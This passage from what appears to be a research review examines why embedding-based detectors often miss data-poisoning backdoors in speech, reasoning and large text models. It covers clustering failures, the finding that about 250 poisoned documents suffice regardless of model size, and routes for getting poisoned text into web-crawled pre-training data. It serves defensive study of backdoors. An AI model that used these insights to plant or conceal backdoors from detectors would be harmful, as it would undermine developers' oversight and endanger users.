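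The method might suit text because instruction data also lack labels and may contain very little poison. But clean text is often isolated in embedding space too. When Jung and colleagues ran DBSCAN on retrieved documents, it labeled about 95% or more of them as noise. CLIP learns a single embedding for each picture, whereas a text generator learns to predict the next token, so its embeddings may not summarize a whole document well. The CLIP study concentrates on image triggers, so its results are weak evidence for text.

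### A speech model that grouped voices by gender

Speech language models connect an audio encoder to a text model. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in a speech language model that transcribes recordings and identifies the speaker's emotion, gender and age. The trigger was a typewriter click. With the main encoder, the attack success rate was about 94% or higher on all four tasks.

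They then ran activation clustering on the encoder's embeddings. Two of the tasks have no fixed set of labels, so they made up a class to inspect for each. For the age task, where the attacker's answer was 25, they pooled all speakers aged 18 to 32. For transcription, they mixed 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones.

K-means with two clusters mostly separated men from women and didn't isolate the poisoned recordings in any task. In the age task, one cluster was 98% male and 35% poisoned, so removing it would have discarded almost twice as many clean recordings as poisoned ones. An encoder trained on several tasks has to represent all of them in the same vector, and the speaker's gender affected that vector more than the click did.

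K-means with four clusters put the poison in a single cluster for every task. But Fortier and colleagues settled on four by trial and error, using their knowledge of which recordings they had poisoned. A defender would also have to work out which cluster to remove. In the emotion task, 84% of one cluster was recordings of the sentence "It's eleven o'clock", spoken by 72 actors. A defender could easily mistake that cluster for the poison.

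### A reasoning model whose triggered inputs looked too normal

Some experimental language models reason in a series of internal vectors instead of writing out their steps. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, tested several detectors on backdoored models of this kind. On a model with 124 million parameters, activation clustering had an AUROC of 55.5%, close to chance.

In this case, K-means had no separate poisoned group to find because training had pulled the triggered inputs tightly into the region where clean inputs with the same answer lie, not because of a stronger natural feature. Parekh measured this by dividing the spread within each answer's group by the spread between the groups. For triggered inputs, the ratio was about 647,000 in a clean model and 56 in the backdoored one.

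A linear classifier trained on labelled clean and triggered inputs separated them perfectly, even at p = 1%, so the embeddings still contained the information needed to tell them apart. Clustering also worked much better on a larger model when the defender could supply both kinds of input, but supplying triggered inputs requires a good guess at the trigger.

On that larger model, which has three billion parameters, distance from the centre of the data had an AUROC of 0.1% and k-means had an AUROC of 8.6%. Parekh counts both as failures, but an AUROC of 0.1% for distance means that triggered inputs almost always lay closer to the centre than clean ones. Flagging the closest inputs instead of the furthest would have given an AUROC of 99.9%. A defender would not know in advance which to flag, but flagging inputs that are either unusually close or unusually far might catch such a backdoor, though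 with more false alarms.

A user who has the model's original table of word vectors can also do a much simpler check. The attack changed the trigger word's entry, so the user can compare the original table with the current one and look for the entry that changed.

### 250 documents in a growing dataset

Filters that depend on p have a bigger problem with large models. In an experiment with 72 models, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents (about 420,000 tokens in total) were enough to implant a backdoor, whatever the model's size. If this holds, p falls as the dataset grows, but the backdoor gets no weaker.

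The next table shows how a fixed count of 250 affects a filter. The third column uses the separation lemma for spectral signatures, in which the required distance grows as p shrinks. The last two columns assume a filter that catches all the poison and has an FRR of 1%.

| Samples in the dataset | p | Distance that the lemma requires | Clean samples flagged | Share of flagged samples that are poisoned |
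|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | about 15σ | 98 | 72% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | about 49σ | 998 | 20% |
| 1 million | 0.025% | about 155σ | 9,998 | 2.4% |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | about 1,549σ | about 1 million | 0.025% |

A smaller distance can be enough in practice, but the trend is the same for any method that relies on variance. With a million samples, nearly all of SEEP's starting points would be clean, and k-means would almost certainly split the data by topic. Spectral signatures could still remove only 375 samples, but all the poison would then have to rank among the top 375 of 100 million.

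Methods that depend on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the data, have a better chance. If 250 documents are nearly identical, HDBSCAN can still find them in a very large collection, since its minimum cluster size doesn't have to grow with the data. But web text also contains huge numbers of harmless near-copies, such as licence notices and product descriptions. Most of these filters also need a model trained on the suspect data, and few developers would train a large model twice just to get embeddings.

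Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and documents that teach it would be easy to find by their perplexity. A second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned samples, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

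The count also refers to documents that reach the training run, so an attacker may have to publish more than 250, depending on how many data cleaning removes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much malicious web content survives crawling and cleaning. They conclude that outsiders could get text into pre-training data by adding it to other people's web pages.

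### What benchmarks of large models leave out

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments on backdoors in text generators and tests seven defences. None of the defences detects backdoors from embeddings, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about methods that do.

It does show that backdoors are harder to remove when they make a model comply with harmful requests than when they make it refuse ordinary ones. When the backdoor made Llama 2 refuse ordinary requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 84%. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words with those of a trusted model, cut it to 0.1%. CROW, which makes the model's internal states change more consistently between layers, cut it to 5%. When the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, CleanGen left an ASR of 42%, and five other defences left it between 83% and 86%.

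The paper compares those figures with an undefended rate of 96%, but the five rates averaged to get 96% are the same ones it reports elsewhere for a sentiment task. Its average for harmful requests is 84%, so the five defences probably had no effect.

Harmful answers differ from one request to the next, so RFTC has no repeated sentence to find. GraCeFul's main tests don't include a backdoor that produces harmful answers. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the attacker inserts chosen content into the responses for one kind of task. The attack uses no separate trigger, so the prompts look entirely normal.

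Filtering one dataset may also not be enough. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pre-training, instruction tuning, training on human feedback and the examples in a prompt as places where a backdoor can enter a language model.

Backdoors from pre-training could be the hardest for embedding methods to detect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models that their developers deliberately trained with harmless triggers, and argues that such backdoors may use the model's existing language circuits instead of creating new ones. If so, a triggered input needn't produce unusual activations. This would also be a problem for the alternative by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which looks for inputs the model handles differently from trusted examples. They reason that a hidden backdoor has to use weight changes that hardly affect clean predictions,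 but this might not be true of a backdoor that shares circuits with ordinary language use.
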